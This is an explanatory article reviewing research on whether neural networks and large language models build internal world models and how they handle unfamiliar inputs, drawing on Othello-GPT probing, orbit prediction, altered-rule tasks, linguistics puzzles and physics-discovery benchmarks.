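Their Newtonian network would probably fail the halved-sun test. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity but not its acceleration, so they contain no information about the sun's mass. In training, the product of G and the sun's mass was always 1. After the mass halved, even a perfect version of this network would still compute the old force and predict the old circle, as the ellipse-fitting method does. To predict the escape, a network needs both the law and a way to infer the new mass.

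### New tasks and unfamiliar inputs

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations. On orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe of the raw coordinates and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass.

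Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. This may explain the failure on our own solar system, but it does not explain the failure to learn the strength of the force, because Vafa and colleagues used 9,000 systems with varied stars for that test.

The best formula recovered from the unchanged network combined an inverse-square term with an unexplained sine term, and in one of the simpler candidates, force increased with distance. For Venus, the correlation was only about 0.4. The network clearly represented something closely related to force, but the evidence that it represented Newton's law is weaker.

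The force experiments also gave the models a new task, mostly on familiar kinds of orbits. This is not covariate shift, because the correct output for the same input changed from a position to a force. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa explains the comparison with Kepler by saying, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

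A network could fail at the new task and still predict the planet's escape correctly if it used the force internally but fine-tuning disrupted that computation. The force would be easy to read from the network with a context of two positions, yet that network would still predict the old circle.

### Tests that change the physics

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the same size as the original on 100,000 one-planet systems, then tested them on altered systems. One version, which predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, had a mean squared error over 64 steps of 0.26 AU² on ordinary systems and 0.44 AU² on systems with higher masses. Its error rose to 1.63 AU² on very elongated orbits, even though the training range included such orbits.

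With four planets, the error rose to 104 AU². Assuming that the planets did not move would have given an error of 97 AU². The simulated planets exerted no force on one another, so each followed the same law as a single planet did in training. The test also changed the distribution of masses, but the network's predictions on ordinary systems did not suggest that it would fail this badly.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks to predict forces and then doubled the star's mass without further training. They measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions of the force, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average fell from 0.34 to 0.27 for the plain network and from 0.54 to 0.41 for the best of nine versions. As the researchers point out, a heavier star pulls harder but in the same direction, so a network that had learned that gravity points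 towards the star would have scored close to 1 both times. The test was also severe because even the original star was about 100 times as heavy as any star in pretraining.

A model with the right equations built in still has to infer their constants. Another of their models took two images of a pendulum as input and predicted its swing using learned equations of motion. Its angle error was 0.22 radians under normal gravity, compared with 0.88 for a model without the equations. When gravity was 1.5 times as strong, its error rose to 0.91, while the other model's was 0.87. The model with the equations had learned one strength of gravity and received no input specifying the new one.

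More varied training can improve a model's predictions for values between those it was trained on. In *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), further training at four strengths of gravity also reduced a model's errors at many of the 13 untrained strengths between them. Predictions are harder for a value far outside the training range, even when the model receives that value as an input.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained simulators of three bodies that attracted one another. The strength of gravity, G, was an input and was always positive in training. At test time, they made G negative, which should make the bodies repel one another. One simulator could use G in any way that fitted the training data, and its predictions were closer to attraction than to repulsion at all three negative values. Another had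 to multiply a learned interaction by G, and its predictions followed the repulsive law at all three. This simulator had learned from attraction how the force varies with distance, but the researchers had built in the multiplication that reverses the force when G is negative.

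## What happens inside a model when the input is unfamiliar

Researchers built the key rule into the three-body simulator, but an ordinary network learns its rules during training. A network that tracks the state and one that relies on enough shortcuts can be equally accurate, so researchers have to look at the activations to tell them apart.

A probe can show that the activations contain the state, but this is weak evidence of a world model because the network may never use the information. The activations of almost any network also carry some trace of the moves, so a powerful probe could reconstruct part of the board itself. Experimenters can measure how much the probe contributes by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network's activations. They need an activation intervention to test whether the network uses the information. They change the activations so that the probe reads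 a different state, then check whether the output changes to match.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small two-layer network, misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe misclassified 26%, so the probe alone cannot explain the low error rate.

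They then edited the board as follows:

1. Run Othello-GPT on part of a game and choose one square.
2. Partway through the network, adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads the other colour on that square.
3. Let the next layer run, then repeat the adjustment, because later layers partly restore the true colour.
4. If the edited board has N legal moves, compare them with the N moves that the network now rates most probable.

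The experiment covered 1,000 edited boards that legal play could have reached and 1,000 that it could not. Each board's error count is the number of illegal moves in the top N plus the number of legal moves missing from it. After the edit, the average was 0.12 for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. If the network had ignored the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, so the network made no errors on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

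The test with unreachable boards is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to choose moves. As whole boards, these were far from anything in training, as Li and colleagues say, but each differed by only one square from a board that had arisen in a legal game, and the short runs of discs that make moves legal were probably familiar. The input was also an ordinary list of moves. No list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the experimenters had to put the board into the network's activations. The test therefore shows that the network can apply the rules to an impossible state, but it doesn't show whether the network can work out the state from unfamiliar text, which it would have to do with a strange prompt.

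### Mine and yours

The probes that worked for Li and colleagues were nonlinear. Their linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT, which predicts both players' moves, represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. A disc that stays black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum recovers its colour poorly.

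A linear probe can do very little computation, so the network itself must be working out the board. The probe also makes the network's representation of the board simple to edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction instead.

| Edit | Average errors if the network ignored it | Average errors after it |
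|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change the owner of a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The finding extends to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

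Othello-GPT does not always seem to need its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler calculation might be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

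### A collection of shortcuts

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after every move, but a game can have up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It therefore has to compute the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, some of which are approximate.

Singh and colleagues quote an example from earlier work of a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The opponent here is the player who has just moved, because it is now the other player's turn. The rule is right if the new disc trapped a run of discs along that line. If the move was legal only because of discs on another line, the rule may be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

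Singh and colleagues also tested neurons that seem to recognise when a move is legal. For each of the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. When that pattern was on the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern but usually incomplete, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

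Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in four general-purpose language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. On prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers did most of the computation. They could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely in subtraction. If a second neuron did the same for answers from 140 to 165 and a third for answers ending in 8, then 158 would be the only answer that all three made more likely.

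Nikankin and colleagues describe language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted their pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems generally fell by less. The heuristics go beyond memorisation in the narrowest sense, because a neuron that responds to a range of numbers can help with a sum that never appeared in training.

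Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the mistakes. In total, though, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. These failures are hard to predict because the input can look ordinary. The models wrote no intermediate steps, and every number was a single token, so a model that works digit by digit may behave differently.

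### What the two readings predict

If Othello-GPT used one general procedure for checking a line of discs everywhere on the board, it could handle a pattern that was missing from its training data, such as a run of exactly four discs along the top edge. A network with a separate rule for each pattern would fail on that run. Both networks would do well on Li and colleagues' unreachable boards, as long as each pattern was familiar and only the combination was new. Both would also pass the test with the missing opening, because leaving out that opening did not remove any kind of pattern from the training data. The rules that Singh and colleagues found refer to particular squares, which is evidence for separate rules, but about half the neurons in the layer they studied most closely did not fit a short rule.

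The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because "world model" describes what a network represents and uses, while "collection of heuristics" describes how it computes that representation. The neuron that responds to A4 helps to update a record of the board, and other neurons use that record to find legal moves. If the heuristics cover every case and correct one another's mistakes, together they are a world model, much like the walker's table of 13 moves. If they cover only some cases, they are a partial world model, which works on any board made up of those cases, including boards that never occurred in training.

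The label "world model" is useful for Othello because the model's move predictions share a record of the board. When experimenters change one square in that record, the whole set of predicted moves changes to suit the new board. In the arithmetic study, many neurons act as heuristics that directly raise the probability of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues did not find a comparable record that would keep a model's answers consistent with one another, so there is less reason to expect the heuristics to work together on unfamiliar problems.

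### A map that works when the text does not

The Othello edits don't show what happens when the text itself is unfamiliar. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which one of the two steps works and the other fails. The networks received a list of connections between neighbouring cells of a maze, then a start and a target, and had to write out the path. One, nicknamed Stan, solved 96.6% of ordinary mazes but failed when the list contained more connections than any list in training.

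To find Stan's internal map, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean, but many correspond to something recognisable, in this case a connection between two cells. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that was not in the text, in 35% of cases Stan behaved as if the connection existed.

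Stan had learned a separate marker for each position in the input, and the positions at the end of a longer list had never occurred in training. The extra text therefore disrupted state inference, but adding a connection directly to the map could still affect the path. This is partial evidence that a model can still apply rules when an input prevents it from inferring the state correctly. The edit failed in 65% of cases and added only one connection at a time.

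### Structures that a language model picks up from the prompt

Othello-GPT and Stan had millions of examples to learn one world from, but a language model often has to learn about a new world from the prompt alone. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use what they learn this way.

In one experiment, common, unrelated words were arranged on a grid, such as four rows of four, and a random walk moved from each word to one of its neighbours. The prompt contained only the resulting sequence of words. In four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the activations gradually came to reflect the grid, so that neighbouring words had more similar activations than words that were far apart.

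When the walk appeared at the start of their own reply, the models could usually continue it with a valid word. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, even though their activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases. The two tasks differed only by a few formatting tokens and a short instruction.

In a harder test, the models were given the walk and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The open-weight models did poorly. Their best results included about 40% on the four-by-four grid, and even that may overstate their use of the grid. For the two-row rule, the examples included six of the eight possible pairs. Those pairs and the word in the question used 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

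When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the same small grid, so learning the rule from examples was not the only difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the structure in the activations was largely "inert", meaning that a probe could read it but the model could not use it for the task. Similarly, the Blocksworld planners' activations separated legal from illegal actions better than their outputs did.

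Alternatively, the models may never have had a usable map. Words that are neighbours on the grid often appear side by side in a random walk, so their activations may become similar just because each contains information about the words before it. A researcher could then reconstruct the grid from the activations even if the model had only learned which words tend to occur together.

Models that write out their reasoning did better, but not reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer current, had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two Gemini models reached nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so they too could apply the rule once they had the state in a usable form.

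### Typos and extra features

A typo is a much milder change. It makes the string unfamiliar but usually leaves the state and the right answer alone. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders to measure what typos do to a model's activations. Their autoencoder turns a list of activations x into feature strengths z, and then turns these back into an approximation of x:

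z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses W, b and D to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises an inaccurate approximation and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. An unusual input should then need more features than normal, or leave a larger error, or both.

To ensure that typos were outside the training distribution, Suresh and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo did not also change how words were split into tokens. When every word in a story contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth of the model's eight layers than for the clean story.

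They then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typos.

GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of words had typos, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75%. If the models had memorised some questions, a single typo might stop them recognising the wording, which would explain part of the steep initial fall. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to avoid memorised questions and found a similar but weaker effect.

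Some of the additional features described as spurious may be accurate. A misspelled word contains information that the correctly spelled word does not, including the fact that it is misspelled. The feature count also depends on the autoencoder, which may need more features to represent a typo because its own training text had none. A higher count suggests that the activations are unusual but does not prove that the model has misunderstood the text.

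Suresh and colleagues tested whether the unusual features cause the errors by fine-tuning Llama to move its features for error-filled speech transcripts towards those for the original passages. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, close to the original model's 60.0% on clean text. But accuracy on clean text also rose, to 67.9%, so the gap between the two shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the gain on transcripts therefore came from the model getting better at the task in general.

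### Linking the state to success on unfamiliar inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In one task, Llama 3 8B had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with an unfamiliar currency format. They already knew where the model represents the result of the comparison in ordinary prompts. They recorded the activations there while the model processed an unfamiliar prompt, then inserted them into runs on ordinary prompts. If those runs then gave the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt, the model had probably reached that answer in its usual way.

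This check ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence and 50% for guessing. It was the best method tested in 8 of 10 settings with altered prompts. Its advantage over confidence was smaller on a general-knowledge test, where the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format. So the model tends to be right on unfamiliar inputs when it computes the same internal quantity it uses on ordinary ones. This is consistent with the quantity causing the correct answers, but an easier prompt could also produce both the usual computation and the right answer.

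To settle the matter, experimenters would have to damage the state representation and see which correct responses the model no longer gives. In small networks, they can do this precisely. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a test of a network trained on Sudoku, using boards where two cells each had only one possible digit left. Removing the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and hardly affected the other cell. The boards were new to the network but not unusual.

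*ORION* (2026) came closer to the required test, using a transformer trained to represent the exact state of a program, but the result was negative. Removing the eight directions that a probe used to read the state left accuracy at 88.2%, while removing the eight directions along which the activations varied most changed it by 15 percentage points. None of 200 attempts to edit the state produced the predicted answer. The researchers could not tell whether the network did not use the state or the editing method was inadequate. In the taxi experiments, strengthening the correct position signal, rather than removing it, helped only modestly.

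To show convincingly that a world model is responsible for a language model's success on unfamiliar inputs, experimenters would start with a model that succeeds on both familiar inputs and inputs that differ from its training data in a specified way, such as states it never saw in training. They would damage its state representation and, in a separate run, damage unrelated activations by the same amount. If shortcuts are enough for familiar inputs but unfamiliar ones require the world model, damaging the state representation should remove most of the unfamiliar successes and leave most of the familiar ones. The unrelated damage must not have the same effect, because unfamiliar inputs may be easier to disrupt with any kind of damage. Restoring the correct state should then recover the lost answers.

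## Large language models on altered tasks and problems without known answers

An experiment that damages a model's state representation requires inputs known to differ from the model's training data, but the training data for the largest language models is mostly unpublished. Researchers therefore try to create unfamiliar inputs by changing the rules of a familiar task, changing how the task is presented, or posing a problem that had no known answer.

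### Familiar tasks with changed rules

The altered-rule design draws heavily on *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. In arithmetic, it changed the number base. In base 9, a column carries at nine, so 25 + 37 is 63 instead of 62. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it had mostly understood the instruction. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score to 88.4%.

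GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common a base was than on how close it was to 10. When it answered without writing out steps, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Base 9 is rarely used, but many textbooks explain it, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their altered worlds were absent from the training data.

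Their chess task changed the starting position but kept the usual rules for moving pieces, so the models faced a new state under familiar rules. They told the models that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, then asked whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet it made no mistakes when asked where the knights and bishops now stood, so it could describe the new state without being able to use it to judge the openings. The much smaller chess network of Mészáros and colleagues nearly always moved legally from shuffled starting positions, but it was shown the board.

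A milder alteration keeps the rules of a task and changes the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and much worse when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark, such as a note that some of the fruit was smaller than average. The text of these problems is new, but a model that has seen the original still has a close match to work from.

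GPT-4 dates from early 2023, so its scores are out of date. The altered task may also be harder than the original, a weakness in the design that better models do not remove. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and a musician asked for a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual one and then transpose it. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect both unfamiliarity and added difficulty. One way to separate them is to give both versions of the task to people.

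### Disguised language puzzles

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. A language model may already know the language, so Khouja and colleagues disguised it by exchanging letters according to rules written for each puzzle.

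The rules for disguising a puzzle must preserve the pattern the solver is meant to discover. In a Turkish puzzle, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A disguise may swap the pair e/i with the pair o/u, but splitting a pair would hide the pattern. The test has 82 puzzles, with up to six disguised versions of each.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, and GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised ones, 0.48. Khouja and colleagues also gave 172 people either the original or a disguised version of six easier puzzles, and people did 5.7% worse on the disguised versions. Models that write out their reasoning did 5.8% worse on the disguised versions of the same six puzzles. The disguise therefore lowered these models' scores on these puzzles about as much as it lowered people's, and the strange spelling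 probably put people off.

Knowledge of the language seems to have mattered more on harder puzzles. Scores fell by almost 0.6 on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles, and at the two highest levels of difficulty the drop was significantly larger for languages with more speakers. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions, in one case with a correct Welsh sentence, but only 2% of the disguised ones. A similar drop appeared on five puzzles that had not yet been published, so the models had not merely memorised answers.

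The tokenizer may also have split the unusual letter sequences into less useful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this by splitting the input to one model, Aya-23-35B, into single characters, which did not help. But the model scored below 9% in every condition, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

Models had improved greatly by the summer of 2026. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave them the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published, and members of the official jury marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score was 70.0. The languages included Komnzo and Yélî Dnye, which have very little text online.

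Sánchez and colleagues removed the language names and background information from the puzzles to test how much the models relied on prior knowledge. Claude's score on an automatic measure fell from 60.1 to 57.2, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 15.2 points to a gain of 10.0. They conclude that prior knowledge did not help significantly. But with so few puzzles, only a very large effect could have been significant, and the models could still have recognised the words themselves. Claude could pick out a genuine word of the language from four options 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% on the same vocabulary test but did worse than Claude on the puzzles, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

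A model can work out much of an obscure language from a page of examples, but the kinds of rule it has to find are more familiar. Suffixes that mark tense and verbs that agree with their subjects occur in many well-documented languages, and past linguistics olympiad puzzles are available with solutions. A solver needs to infer which familiar kinds of rule the language uses and then apply them to new words.

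The jury's comments give some evidence about whether the models had built one consistent picture of each language. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored at silver-medal level, gave a wrong account of colour words in Yélî Dnye in its early answers, then switched to the correct one when a later question asked directly how the words were formed. Part of this inconsistency comes from the set-up, since the model answered each question in a separate prompt. But a solver who had worked out the language once would have given the same analysis each time, just as Othello-GPT's predicted moves all depend on one record of the board. The models also missed some broad patterns. Some of the students identified the element "-a-" in Komnzo sentences about the less recent past, but none of the models did.

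### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to gather its own evidence, whereas an olympiad puzzle supplies it all at the start. The benchmark alters known physical laws, and the model chooses experiments, sees the results and proposes a formula, so a model that recites the textbook law fails. The alterations keep the units consistent, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains in a review of such tests. For example, gravity could be inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5 if the units of the gravitational constant changed to match. Each of 12 areas of physics has three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system, for a total of 324 tasks.

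Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could often recover simple altered laws, but did much worse when the surrounding system was complex or the measurements were slightly noisy. Access to a programming tool sometimes made the stronger models worse, because they stopped exploring and settled for a formula that fitted the data they already had.

A formula can fit the data without being the underlying law, as an ellipse fits a planet's orbit without stating the law of gravity. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) therefore scores NewtonBench answers in two ways. First, Google's model Gemini 4 Argon judges whether the proposed formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. Second, the two formulas' predictions are compared on 5,000 inputs. A wrong law can do well on the second measure if its predictions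 happen to be close over the range of those inputs. A formula with the right form but a badly estimated constant can pass the first and still predict poorly. To handle unfamiliar inputs, a model needs both the right form and accurate constants, as did the network that had to predict a planet's escape from a lighter sun.

It is debatable how unfamiliar these worlds are. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes interactive physics tests for typically taking standard laws, shifting their parameters and telling the model which variables matter. If a model is told that force depends on two masses and a distance, finding a new exponent is mostly curve fitting. DiscoverPhysics instead uses non-standard kinds of force law, and the model has to place test particles, observe their noisy paths and revise its guess.

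*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a useful control. Fourteen of its 15 basic scenes change one physical law in a room of movable objects. The other scene has ordinary physics, with three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. A model with a learned bias towards reporting altered laws might report one involving the tile, and a test with only altered worlds would not reveal that error.

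*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, in which a model tries to find a law that fits unseen observations better than the published formula does. Models showed some ability to do this but were unreliable. They also did not consistently choose the best law from their own lists of candidates, so they sometimes failed to recognize a better law they had already produced.

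### The dispute over written reasoning

Most of the stronger results above came from models that write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that such reasoning reproduces patterns from training and fails outside them. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

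The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns ABLE into NOYR. The other rotates the string, which turns NOYR into RNOY. Each training example applied two operations in a row and showed the intermediate string. When training included three of the four possible ordered combinations, a model gave a completely correct solution for the fourth in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 100% when the tested combination was in its training data. Accuracy also fell sharply when strings had a different length from those in training. A small amount of further training on the missing combination enabled the models to solve it. Zhao and colleagues, who call chain-of-thought a "brittle mirage", see this as extending the range of familiar patterns, not as teaching the model to reason.

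The experiment establishes its narrow claim very well, because the test combination was absent from the training data. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* (2025), replied that tiny models trained on letter strings reveal little about large models, which reason in ordinary language and can notice a mistake and try something else.

The training data may matter even more than the size of the model. Three combinations are too few to favour the general rule, "apply the first operation, then the second", over a separate rule for each combination. Both fit the training examples, like the two rules for the walker with and without a wall at position 4. A model trained on thousands of combinations would be more likely to learn the general rule, because storing a separate rule for each would be inefficient. Training on random walks through Manhattan had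 a comparable effect.

The disguised puzzles test large models more directly. Written reasoning improved scores on them, which it should hardly have done if it worked only on familiar text. Claude 3.7 scored 0.44 with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it, and o3-mini went from 0.13 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.31 at its highest. Zhao and colleagues could fairly answer that the puzzles were still of a familiar kind, even if the letters were not. But they could say this after any success, because every solvable problem resembles something in the training data in some respect. The claim can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which resemblance matters, as Zhao and colleagues did in their own experiment.

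Written steps don't always help, either. They lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%, possibly because the model had been recalling some of the sums. The olympiad challenge also included an open contest for models small enough to run on one modest graphics card within 30 minutes. Among the 25 teams that tried prompting with and without step-by-step reasoning, asking for it lowered the score by an average of 1.55 points, and none of the top ten entries used it. This may be due more to the short time limit, which penalises long answers, than to the models.

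### Simulated households, shops and terminals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate the world behind a task, whereas researchers in the tests so far had to guess from a model's answers whether it represented that world. An agent, itself a language model, types an action such as "open cabinet 3", and the simulator must write what happens next and whether the task is complete. One setting was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. After training on 40,000 recorded games, a simulator with 7 billion parameters predicted 99.87% of the game's responses word for word.

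They then let seven agents play inside the simulator and compared the results with those from the real game. They also replayed the actions from the simulated games in the real game. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Test games | Real game | Simulator | Simulated actions replayed in real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| Known rooms, new layouts | 53.6 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
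| New rooms | 56.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

The simulator did about as well in new rooms as in the standard games. Some models had larger errors than the averages suggest. GPT-4-turbo completed 65% of the tasks with new layouts in the real game but only 51% in the simulator, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better in the simulator. Most plans that worked in the simulator also worked in the real game, though.

The game ALFWorld has 120 rooms of four types: kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, *ALFWorld*). Its "unseen" test set has rooms that do not occur in training, with different furniture and layouts, but the same six kinds of task. The rules are also the same throughout, so a fridge in a new kitchen still cools a mug. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the last row as including entirely new room types, which this design doesn't support. They also label the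 "seen" set out-of-distribution, whereas Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, who built the game, regard it as a test within the training distribution.

The simulator also received a full description of the house at the start, including the contents of closed cupboards. One description states that cabinet 3 is closed and that anyone who opens it will see a mug, so predicting the response to "open cabinet 3" takes little more than copying. Later responses are harder because they must reflect that the agent has moved the mug. The test therefore shows that the model can update a new state under familiar rules, but it hardly tests state inference because the starting state was given in full, as it was with the chess boards.

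When the prompt leaves out the state of WebShop, a simulated online shop, a language model simulating it has to invent the results of a product search. Purchases that agents made in this simulation worked in WebShop itself only about two-thirds as often as purchases they made there directly. For GPT-4o, the ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation began with real search results. The missing information had caused most of the gap, at least for that agent.

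Unfamiliar behaviour was also a problem. The training games came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents do things that GPT-4o would not. In SciWorld, a game of simple laboratory tasks, plans that GPT-4o-mini made in simulation succeeded in the real game about half as often as its direct attempts at the real game. When the training games came from four different agents, that ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial for robustness, but the rise corresponds to only about eight more successes in 200 games. For the four agents that supplied no training games, the average success rate of replayed plans rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. The taxi experiments are stronger evidence than this one that varied behaviour helps.

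*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a larger successor, raises the same question about what counts as new. It describes simulators trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, web browsers, phones and other software. It tests them on interactions from other companies' models attempting well-known benchmarks, and calls this test "entirely out-of-distribution". That label is reasonable for the source of the data, since the tasks and agents may well be new to the simulator. But it is misleading about the rules the simulator has to predict, because the training data include a great many terminal sessions and a Linux command has the same effect whoever types it.

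### Problems nobody had solved

A training set cannot contain the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so a model given the unsolved mathematics problems of 2026 could not simply recall the answers, as it might with a disguised puzzle.

One example concerns invariant subspaces, which an operator maps into themselves. The axis of a spinning ball is one, because the rotation keeps points on the axis there. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude with a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found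 the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

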